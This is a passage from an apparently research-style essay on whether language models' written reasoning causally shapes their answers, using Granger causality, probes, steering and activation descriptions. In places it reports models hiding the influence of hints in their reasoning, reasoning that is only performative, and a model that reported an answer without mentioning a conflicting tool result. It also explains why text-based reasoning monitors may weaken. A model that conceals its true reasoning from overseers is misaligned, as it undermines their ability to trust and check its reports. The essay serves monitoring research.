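Suppose that half of a set of problems contain B = 2 + 3 and half contain B = 2 + 1, with A = 1 + B in both, and that the model decodes greedily. The ideal score for the written value of B is zero, because the activations already encode the problem. But if the analyst conditions only on past readings of the probe for A, which are at chance until the model writes B, the written digit predicts whether the probe will settle on 6 or 4, so it scores one bit. Adding the equation for B to both forecasts returns the score to zero, even though the model is the same. The one-bit result is what we would expect if the model depended on the text, but it would also appear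 if the model had worked out A early in a form that the probe could not yet read. Omitting the prompt can also make the activations seem to drive the text, because they encode the prompt.

A simple regression can also miss a dependence completely. Let a probe read the model's current verdict on a claim, y, as 0 or 1. Each sentence either reverses the verdict (x = 1) or leaves it alone (x = 0), with equal probability. The next verdict is

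y_t = x_{t−1} XOR y_{t−1}

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Neither input alone is any help in predicting y_t, but together they determine it. A linear regression would find no useful weight for either one, while the transfer entropy from x to y is 1 bit.

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses this rule to argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. An observer who already knows the old verdict gains the bit by learning x, and so attributes it to the text. But the bit comes from x and the old verdict together, since an observer who started with x would gain it by learning the old verdict. In general, conditioning on one source removes the information that both sources provide and adds the information available only from their combination. Transfer entropy includes both this joint information and any information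 that only x provides.

The second example from James and colleagues has three series, with z_t = x_{t−1} XOR y_{t−1}. A comparable case would be a probe that reads whether two written claims disagree, where each is equally likely to be true or false. The transfer entropy from either claim to the probe is zero, although changing either one would flip the reading. When the test also conditions on the other claim, the score rises to 1 bit. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject the claim that it tracks information moving from one place to another. Their criticism probably matters for language models, where the effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it. It does not show that the text lacks influence, since in both examples an edit to x would change the outcome.

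Jonas and Kording (2017) have already checked a practical Granger test against known wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as it started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip is deterministic and has 3,510 enhancement-mode transistors, and engineers had already mapped all its connections. For the Granger analysis, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching activity over regions of the chip, much as brain recordings combine the activity of many neurons. They divided the recordings into 100 one-millisecond trials for each game and ran a conditional test with 20 lags.

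The test correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, and that the registers, which hold small amounts of data, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. The inferred network varied between games even though the wiring was identical. Since the processor is deterministic, an ideal forecaster who knew its full state and wiring could have predicted every transistor's state without using any regional averages. Reducing the chip to a few averages discards some of that information, so one region's average can help predict another's whether or not the first region influences the second.

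Jonas and Kording got more reliable causal facts by intervening, but these did not explain how the chip works. They disabled the transistors one at a time and found 186 whose loss prevented exactly one of the games from drawing its first frame. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

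## Hidden common causes of the text and the later activations

An analyst who records only a probe score and a few text labels leaves out nearly everything the model computes. The most misleading omission may be an early answer, as in the answer-first model, because it can make the text a good predictor of activations that the text does not affect.

### A false link from text to activations

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions and writes one trace for each. Let P be the answer it reaches while reading the question, 1 for yes and 0 for no, with both equally likely. The analyst doesn't record P but records three other values. An early probe reading, Z₀, matches P with probability 0.7. A written step, X, which supports yes (1) or no (0), and a later probe reading, Z, each match P with probability 0.9. All three values depend only on P and their own independent noise, so X has no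 effect on Z. This is a noisy version of the answer-first model.

Take the traces in which the early probe reads 1. If the text also supports yes, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(P = 1 | Z₀ = 1, X = 1) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.955

and the chance that the later probe reads 1 is

0.955 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.1 ≈ 0.864

If the text supports "no", the chance that P = 1 falls to 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.206, and the chance that Z = 1 falls to 0.265. So the text improves the forecast even for someone who already knows the early probe reading, Z₀. The transfer entropy is 0.26 bits, out of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty that remain given Z₀. The text is also a less noisy record of P than the early probe, which makes the false link stronger.

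Now let an experimenter choose X by hand. The written step no longer carries any information about P, which equals 1 with probability 0.7 whenever Z₀ = 1. Whether the experimenter writes yes or no,

Pr(Z = 1 | Z₀ = 1, do(X)) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The observed gap of 0.60 between 0.864 and 0.265 is entirely due to P.

### A second model with the same data

In 1,000 traces from this model, the analyst would expect these counts:

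| Early probe Z₀ | Text X | Traces with Z = 1 | Traces with Z = 0 | Share with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 285 | 45 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 125 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 1 | 125 | 45 | 0.735 |
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 285 | 0.136 |

A text-dependent model can produce the same table without any P. Let Z₀ be a fair coin, and let the model write a step X that matches Z₀ with probability 0.66. The model then computes Z directly from Z₀ and X, using the shares in the last column as its probabilities. Every expected count stays the same, but changing X from 0 to 1 by hand now raises the chance that Z = 1 by 0.60, from 0.265 to 0.864 when Z₀ = 1 and from 0.136 to 0.735 when Z₀ = 0.

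The two models agree on all eight frequencies, and a larger sample would only give better estimates of those frequencies. Any statistic calculated from these records, whether an F-statistic or the error of a large neural network, therefore has the same distribution under both models. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. A quantity is identifiable only if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class. The effect of X is 0 under one model and 0.60 under the other, so it is not identifiable from these records.

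Many other models belong to this class. For example, a model that was answer-first on half the questions and text-dependent on the rest would produce the same table with an average effect of 0.30. Of the 500 traces with Z₀ = 1, 285 have X = 1 and Z = 1, and another 170 have X = 0. If an experimenter had forced X to 1 in all 500, Z would have been 1 in at least 285 of them and at most 455. If X had been forced to 0, Z would have been 1 in at least 45 and at most 375. The table therefore allows any effect from (285 − 375) / 500 = −0.18 to (455 − 45) / 500 = 0.82, and the traces with Z₀ = 0 give the same range. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the data whether writing yes makes a later reading of yes more or less likely.

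### Hidden causes and hidden mediators

Elvira gives a physiological example in which breathing is the hidden common cause, like P. Breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and in this simplified version neither of those affects the other. If a researcher records only heart rate and blood pressure, a Granger test can show a link between them, even though changing the heart rate would not change the blood pressure.

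A hidden mediator is an unrecorded variable on the path from one recorded series to another, so the effect that passes through it is real. The missing third series in Elvira's five-series chain was a mediator, and so are the unrecorded activations between a written step and a late probe.

To estimate the whole effect of a written step X, the analyst should condition on common causes, which create a false link between X and later activations, but not on mediators, which carry X's effect. The order of events in a trace helps to tell them apart. An activation that the model computed before it wrote X can't be a mediator, but one that it computed afterwards may carry the early answer, the effect of X, or both. The analyst should therefore condition on activations from before X and leave out later ones. A standard Granger test may break this rule because it conditions on the target's most recent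 past, which can include activations recorded after the model wrote X.

### Money and income

Economists disagreed for a long time about a similar problem. In 1963 Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz reported that growth in the US money supply tended to rise and fall before national income did. Friedman and other monetarists argued that erratic monetary policy was the main cause of booms and recessions.

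Tobin's *Money and Income* (1969) compares the timing of money and income in two model economies. In one, money drove the business cycle, roughly as Friedman believed. In the other, money had no effect on anything, because the banking system supplied whatever amount people wanted to hold. Cagan's *Money-Income Causality* (1989) explains how money could still move first in this second economy. During a boom, rising incomes bring in more tax, so the government borrows less and issues fewer bonds. The public's financial wealth then grows more slowly, and so does the part of its demand for money that depends on wealth. The money supply follows that demand down before income peaks, so to an observer it looks as though tight money ended the boom.

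At a conference in 1969, Tobin reported that the model economy in which money is powerless reproduced the timing in Friedman and Schwartz's data exactly, while the one driven by money fitted it much less well. He concluded that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever". By Tobin's account, Friedman replied that he knew it wasn't. Cagan considers Tobin's conclusion too strong, because the long lead in Tobin's model depends on large government deficits, which were unusual for most of US history, and because a lead can be suggestive when other knowledge of the economy points the same way. These are reasonable objections to the model as a description of the United States, but it only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample.

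Tobin's model was deterministic, so economists could not test it statistically against data. In 1972 Christopher Sims used a version of Granger's test to examine whether money influences income or income influences money. Sims (2011) recalls in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* that the monetarists had regressed income on current and past money. If income also influenced money, future values of money should have helped to explain income, but they did not. Econlib's *Christopher A. Sims* quotes the 1972 paper's conclusion that postwar US data agreed with one-way causality from money to income, but not from income to money. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes Sims's description of the method as a "sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the fallacy of treating whatever came earlier as the cause. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions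 for Causal Inference?*, saw the work as a challenge to the accepted view that causal inference requires a model and prior assumptions.

The result weakened in a 1980 study, when Sims added an interest rate to the forecast and money stopped helping to predict postwar output. Other economists got less clear-cut results. In Cagan's similar regression on quarterly data from 1951 to 1987, the interest rate made money much less significant but did not eliminate its significance (p = 0.035). In 1989 Sims described an economy in which the central bank raises interest rates when money grows faster. Money appears to cause income there, although monetary policy has almost no effect on output. Sims now calls the monetarists' view of business cycles "essentially incorrect", even though their regression passed his test. He still thinks monetary policy has some effect, since later studies found that tighter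 policy reduces output, but it accounts for only a modest part of business cycles.

The interest rate also shows how hard it can be to tell a common cause from a mediator. Sims at first treated it as a sign of outside events that moved both money and output. Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1983 that a central bank may conduct policy by setting interest rates. In that case policy affects output through the interest rate, and conditioning on the rate hides a real effect. The regression looks the same under both interpretations. Money can also fail the Granger test when monetary policy affects output. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, which extends Tobin's argument, gives examples of economies in which money does not Granger-cause output, yet the rule for adjusting the money supply changes how much output varies.

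Tobin suggested, perhaps not very seriously, that the monetarists might persuade the Federal Reserve to run a controlled experiment on the money supply. The equivalent experiment on a language model is easy to run. How far an analyst can get without one still matters, because many developers don't publish their models' weights and stored traces are plentiful.

### Conditioning on more activations

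The simplest remedy is to add activations from before the written step to both forecasts. This works if those activations, in the form the analyst uses, contain everything that influences both the step and the later reading. In the example, recording P itself would reduce the text's contribution to zero.

Controlling for an imperfect record of P does not close the gap between the two forecasts. If the early probe matched P with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, the gap for traces with Z₀ = 1 would shrink from 0.60 to 0.39. At 0.99 it would still be 0.07, which a few thousand traces could distinguish from zero. Adding probes helps to the extent that they make different errors. Probes from neighbouring layers probably make many of the same errors, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives.

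Conditioning on the complete set of activations would meet the requirement to account for common causes, but the set is far too large for a regression. The analyst therefore has to choose a summary without knowing which activations hold the early answer. If the effect disappears after conditioning on a few well-chosen summaries, a hidden common cause is a likely explanation. If the effect remains, there may still be a common cause that the summaries missed.

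### Comparing traces from one prompt

With a language model, an analyst has a better option that economists never had, which is to run the same prompt many times. The activations before the first written token are the same in every run. If the model settles on P while reading the question, P is constant across runs and can't produce a correlation between X and Z.

This comparison distinguishes the two models, which the table could not. For a question with P = 1, the later probe in the answer-first model reads 1 in 90% of traces, whether the written step supports yes or no. In the text-dependent model, that share differs by 0.60 between traces that support yes and traces that support no. The analyst only has to track which traces share a prompt and compare traces within each prompt, without a hypothesis about where the model stores P.

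The method assumes the model fixes its early answer before it writes anything, but this will often be false in reasoning traces. Suppose the model has not fixed an answer at the start, and the words it happens to sample in the opening sentence lead it to a particular theorem. It may then settle on yes, while another run from the same prompt settles on no. P again varies between traces and influences everything after it, so the false link returns, although its ultimate source is now an earlier piece of text.

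The analyst can remove that variation too by comparing only traces that are identical up to the step in question. If the software's arithmetic is exactly repeatable, identical text gives identical activations, so any difference at the next token comes from the sampler. Long traces almost never match by accident, so the analyst would have to create matches by restarting the model from a chosen point, which is already a kind of experiment. Predictable steps are also a problem because nearly all the traces will word them the same way, leaving little to compare.

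### Corrections that use only the recorded series

Statisticians have also developed methods that try to detect or remove hidden influences without any new measurements. They rely on assumptions about what a hidden influence looks like. One approach, which Elvira attributes to Basu and colleagues, splits the matrix of forecasting weights into two parts:

Φ = L + R

L has low rank, which means a few underlying patterns generate all its entries. It captures the effects of a few hidden factors that act on many series at once. R is sparse, with most entries zero, and the analyst interprets it as the real network.

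An early answer might well behave like L and affect many probes at once, but so might the text. A written step that changes every probe reading fills one column of Φ with nonzero weights, and a matrix with a single nonzero column has rank one. The correction could then attribute a real effect of the text to a hidden factor. It assumes that real influences are narrow and hidden ones broad, and there is little reason to expect that in a transformer, where any later position can attend to a written token. The method also needs many series to find a pattern, so it can't work in an example with only three variables.

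PCMCI does not address hidden common causes, because it assumes that the record includes every relevant driver. When Elvira hid the middle series of the five-series chain, PCMCI produced the same three false direct links as the standard Granger test. In the yes-or-no example, it would keep the link from the text to the later probe, because X and Z remain dependent given Z₀.

Two related methods, tsFCI and LPCMCI, allow for missing variables. They can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they can't recover the hidden variable or its connections. They can sometimes rule out explanations by finding two series that are independent given some conditioning set. The table contains no such pair, since any two of Z₀, X and Z are dependent with or without conditioning on the third. The most that these methods could report is that X affects Z, something unseen affects both, or both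 are true, which is correct for these data but adds nothing to what the analyst already knew.

A more ambitious approach is to model the hidden variables explicitly. Elvira used a method called GraphEM on the same chain, with 50,000 observations, and recovered every link, including those to and from the series that was missing from the data. But Elvira had to specify that there were five underlying series and how the measurements related to them. With only four specified, GraphEM could not recover the missing one. The yes-or-no example also depends on prior knowledge. An analyst who assumes that one hidden variable explains all three recorded values will fit the answer-first model and get an effect of zero, while one who assumes no hidden variable will get 0.60. Both models fit perfectly. For a real language model, nobody knows how many hidden variables there are or how they relate to the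 recorded probes.

### Data from several environments

Another idea is to collect data under different conditions and see which links change. Many methods treat the links that stay the same as more likely to be causal. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail. In its example, consumer sentiment affects the sales of two kinds of product in every region. If sentiment has the same effect everywhere, the false link between the two products is as stable as a real one, and adding more regions does not help.

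Their method, GRACE, looks instead for links that change between environments. For example, a promotion in one region might alter how strongly sales of one product influence sales of another, but it would not alter a false link due to consumer sentiment. GRACE divides the forecasting weights into a part that all environments share and deviations specific to each one, and adds a hidden component to absorb the effects of missing variables. It does not need labels showing which links changed or in which environments.

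Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear systems under three main conditions. First, something must alter the link in at least one environment but fewer than half of them, which means one to four environments out of ten. If the link is the same in every environment, GRACE provides no evidence that it is real. Second, the change must be large enough that a penalty on small deviations does not reduce it to zero. Third, the hidden variables' contribution to the forecast must be the same in every environment.

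The last of the three conditions is the hardest to meet with reasoning traces. An analyst might use sets of easy and hard problems as environments, since Jia and Mu's results suggest that the text has more influence on hard ones. But difficulty probably also affects whether the model has an early answer, so the hidden influence would change too. Blocking later positions from attending to the written step in some runs would be more targeted, but it might also disturb the hidden pathway, because the activations at the step's positions may carry the early answer as well. An experimenter who can block attention also knows which runs were altered and can compare them directly, without GRACE.

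### Reading the early answer directly

If the problem is that nobody has measured P, a better instrument might solve it. An analyst using a probe must decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a tool that removes this requirement. The tool consists of two copies of a language model, trained together. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the vector, tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

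One of their cases is close to the example of P. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, the final answer drew on both numbers, but more heavily on the precomputed 491.

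An analyst could take such readings just before each written step and add them to both forecasts. This would remove the false link if the descriptions captured the early answer without error, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions are less reliable on specific details, such as an early answer of 491, than on broad themes. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the analyst could use recurrence to filter out some of the false ones.

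The researchers measured these error rates on claims they could check against the input, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model had concluded. The describing copy is itself a capable language model, and they warn that it might infer more than the activation encodes. On an easy sum, it might work out the answer from a vector that encoded only the question. The analyst would then record an early answer that the original model never had, and adjusting for it could wrongly reduce the apparent effect of the text.

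Describing the activations once per sentence takes far less computation than describing them at every position. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so a trace of 4,208 tokens would need about 72,000 tokens of description at one per sentence, compared with more than two million at one per position. Other researchers can also use the released versions for open models instead of training their own, which took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for a model with 27 billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. In one such test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a model's plan for a rhyme and converted the edit into a change in the activations. The model switched its rhyme about half the time.

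## Answers that can be read from activations before the text states them

An early answer is one that the activations hold before the text states it, such as the 491 that Claude Opus 4.6 apparently worked out before calling its tool. Researchers have found many early answers with probes, and people often infer that anything the model writes afterwards plays no part in producing the answer. This inference relies on the order of events, as a Granger test does, but here the activations come first.

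### How early the answer appears

Boppana and colleagues looked for early answers in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each trace, they tried to find the final answer in three ways. A probe decoded it from the activations so far. Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model choose immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it indicated, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate one.

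On the MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor from the start. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best probe was right 88% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy over the trace, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its answers could be read from its activations noticeably earlier than from its text.

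One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned more than 90% confidence to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but they do not mean the model is deceptive. It may be rational to keep reasoning after reaching a confident answer if only accuracy counts.

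Part of the early gap probably comes from the monitor's instructions. The researchers let the monitor answer "N/A" to discourage it from solving the question itself, while the probe always had to pick an option. Forced answering is better evidence of an early answer because it shows that the model can already produce one, though it doesn't show that the model would have kept that answer.

### Changing the early answer

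A probe can read an early answer that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues (2026) therefore also tried to change the answer by steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. An early experiment in this line of work tested Gemma-2-9B-IT on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether a social act is acceptable, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and trained linear probes on 100 examples of each kind. On 150 new examples, probes at the best layers had an AUC above 0.9 for every kind except logical deduction.

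A linear probe's weights also define a direction in the activations. If w is the weight vector of a probe for "yes", the experimenter can push an activation vector h towards "yes" or "no" with

h ← h + αw

where the sign of α sets the direction of the push and its size sets the strength. The researchers did this throughout the trace, on questions that the model had answered correctly, and always pushed towards the wrong answer. The answer changed more often as they increased the strength from 0 to 8. Above 8, the text was often too incoherent to grade.

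GPT-4 then classified 69 of the sports traces produced with the strongest push. In 34, the model stated true facts but gave an answer that did not follow from them, which suggests that the push affected the answer without going through the text. In another 31, the model stated a false fact that supported the answer, such as that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball. In these traces, the push may have worked partly through the text, since the false fact could have influenced the answer that followed.

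The experiment is good evidence that the probe's direction affects the final answer. It is weaker evidence that the early answer affects the final one, because the steering continued until the model had answered. Steering only before the first written token would test the early answer's effect more directly. Steering might also have changed what the model recalled about the athletes, in which case it may have reasoned normally from altered facts.

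In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. In some traces, the model switched to the hinted option but never mentioned the hint. Probes applied before the trace began picked out these cases about as well as a GPT-5 nano monitor that read the whole trace, and probes applied at the end did better than the monitor. The early probes might only detect that the model is unsure about the question, and therefore likely to follow a hint, rather than that it has already settled on an answer.

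The models in this study also used greedy decoding, so the activations before the trace determined every later token, including the answer. In principle, a powerful enough probe could predict any such model's answer from those activations by carrying out the rest of the computation itself, even if the answer depended on the text the model went on to write. A correct prediction before the trace is evidence that the model already had an answer only if the probe is too simple to do this.

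### The answer or the next word

To compare several candidate answers in its written reasoning, a model has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that seems to read the final answer may be reading the next name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two signals by fitting the same kind of probe at the same positions to two targets, the candidate the model would name next and the model's final answer.

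Their main experiment used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers in random order. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. The researchers selected correct traces in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. They applied the probes at the token just before the first wrong candidate, so the next candidate mentioned always differed from the final answer. With K candidates, chance accuracy is 1/K for the final answer. It is 1/(K − 1) for the next candidate mentioned, because a probe could learn to rule out the right answer.

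| Model and task | Traces | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical deduction puzzles come from a public benchmark, and some of the positions tested there came after the model had already named the right answer. To compare the two targets, Han and colleagues subtract chance from each accuracy and take the difference. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth this is

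(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

with a 95% interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The result did not depend on using the last layer, where the activations have to determine the next token. The gap was about as large at layer 20 of 32.

The probe could read the final answer only briefly. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, which is chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. If the model kept a lasting record of a settled answer in the same form, accuracy should not drop as soon as the model has written the answer.

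The low scores might also mean that the probe was insensitive. Han and colleagues tested this by adding a vector for the right answer to the activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 22.1% with nothing added. So the probe would probably have found a moderately strong signal of this kind, but the model could still have held the answer in a form that the probe does not detect.

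### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions, with its reasoning mode turned on, and got the opposite result. They used a probe that, like the one Boppana and colleagues used, draws on the whole trace so far. Wherever the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer, they used the probe to predict both that option and the final answer. The baseline for each was to always guess its most common letter. At layer 22, the probe beat this baseline by 0.230 for the next mention and by 0.628 for the final answer.

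The final answer is an easier target because it stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing, so the two figures can't be used to compare how much information the activations hold about each. But several checks suggest that the probe does read the model's final answer from the activations. Its score was 0.402 above the baseline before the trace had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself.

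The researchers can't say why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments. The model is probably not the whole explanation, because results for Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 0.356 at layer 19, in an exploratory run with the second method. The imminent-mention signal therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions. However, researchers can't tell whether a final-answer probe is reading the final answer or the next mention unless they also run a next-mention probe at the same positions.

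Neither experiment shows what the model would do if the signal changed, so Han and colleagues tried two interventions on DecisionDepth. They first steered the layer-20 activations along the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where Qwen3.5-4B writes its final answer, where a working method should be able to change that answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. Steering just before a distractor changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Because the check failed, they draw no conclusion from the steering and do not count it as evidence against Cox and colleagues.

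In a second, exploratory intervention on 397 traces, they replaced the full layer-20 vector from just before the model named one candidate with the vector from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same trace. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

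The effect on the next mention is close to what we would expect, since the vector just before a name has to contain the information later layers need to produce it. The lack of effect on the answer is more interesting, but the researchers did not define in advance what would count as no effect. It also does not show that the model makes no use of the text, because a model that depends on the text could discuss the wrong candidates in a different order and still reach the right one, as long as the steps that eliminate them remain.

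### Early answers that the text can still change

Even when a probe predicts an early answer with high confidence, the model may later abandon that answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the choices. At step 38, the model began discussing the differences between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed to option C.

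Such reversals seem to be uncommon on easy questions. The researchers tried ending each DeepSeek-R1 trace as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's reading as the answer. This saved 67.7% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33.4% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Much of the text after that point was therefore not needed to get the right answer.

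Text that a model doesn't need for a correct answer can still influence the answer it gives. An accountant might guess the total of a column correctly at a glance 97% of the time but always report the sum worked out on paper. Leaving out the written sum would reduce accuracy only slightly, but changing one entry in it would change the reported total. A model may likewise have an early answer and still report whatever its written steps lead to. The probe's reading would then match the final answer in nearly every trace, because the steps usually lead to the same answer, even though the text determined the final answer every time.

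Boppana and colleagues also looked at whether written changes of direction come before or after changes in the activations. The monitor labelled steps as turning points if the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Turning points are more common in traces where the probe detects uncertainty, which is some evidence that they are not purely performative.

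To study the timing, Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of a probe shift, and for probe shifts soon after turning points. They defined a probe shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. This method is close to a Granger test in both directions, but it does not control for the past of either series. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a probe shift as in windows without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before probe shifts. The patterns changed substantially with the window length and the size of shift required, and the researchers found no consistent order.

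A full Granger test would also work poorly on the 215 confident traces, because the probe reading stays between 90% and 100%, which leaves little variation for the text to predict.

### Late answers that may not depend on the text

Kudo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen2.5-7B across five levels of arithmetic problem, with up to three calculations each. For every value that the model had to calculate to reach the answer, probe accuracy passed their 90% threshold only during the trace. When the problem stated B directly, the probe could read it before the trace began. When a problem included a variable that the answer did not require, the probe's accuracy for it never exceeded 44%, so the model may not have calculated it.

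We would expect this timing from a text-dependent model, but a probe can also read the answer late because it is too weak to find it earlier. Boppana and colleagues would have missed the early answers if they had used only single-token linear probes, which never got above 32% accuracy on MMLU.

A probe may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. When Han and colleagues tried their whole-trace probe on DecisionDepth, only 2 of 12 probes for Qwen3.5-4B's next mention improved on their training data. The simpler probe had read the next mention almost perfectly on the same kind of puzzle, though under different conditions. The researchers therefore treated the failure as a problem with the probe or its training, not as evidence that the information was missing.

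Information can also drop out of a probe's readings and come back. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify the hinted option at different points in the trace. Accuracy was high at the beginning, near chance in the middle and high again towards the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, where the model could attend to it from any later position, so these readings don't show that the model lost the hint or that the text later supplied it.

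Finally, a model may calculate the answer late without using its written steps. In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, it could write "B = 5" but still compute 6 directly from the problem when it reaches A. A probe for A would stay near chance until late in the trace, as in the text-dependent model. Kudo and colleagues note that probe accuracy typically rose a few tokens before each value appeared, so some of their late readings may be of the digit the model was about to write.

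Besides measuring timing, Kudo and colleagues ran the model on one problem, saved its activations, and inserted some of them into a run on a second problem. Each replacement covered four layers and the tokens of one equation. After the model had written its reasoning, replacing activations in the reasoning could change the final answer to the first problem's answer, but replacing activations in the problem statement could not. The answer depended most on the last few steps, and each step depended on the one before it.

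This is much stronger evidence than the late probe readings, and it makes it unlikely that these models calculate the answer directly from the problem at the last moment. But it does not completely separate the written words from the computation around them, because the activations at the position of a written 5 encode the 5 itself and can also contain results that the model calculated there from earlier text. Changing the written digit and letting the model recompute those activations would test the text's effect more directly.

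### Reasoning that needs less writing

How often a model has an answer before the answer appears in its text depends on how much it can work out before it writes. A model that can do more in each step of computation needs to write less.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI reports that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. A base model is a language model after its initial training to predict text and before any further training. Its perplexity measures how poorly it predicts new text:

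perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Developers routinely try to lower perplexity, so the ability to reason without writing may improve even if nobody aims for it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between the two. A correlation can't show whether better prediction itself produces the ability, since models with lower perplexity often differ in size and training data as well.

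OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. draganover's example is GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through some of its layers more than once, so a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one without becoming a written token. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long chain of dependent calculations has to go through the text. A fixed number of passes still limits the length of the chain, but a looped model can complete a longer one before it writes anything.

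We should therefore expect early answers to become more common on questions of a given difficulty. Results across model sizes are consistent with this. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer much earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

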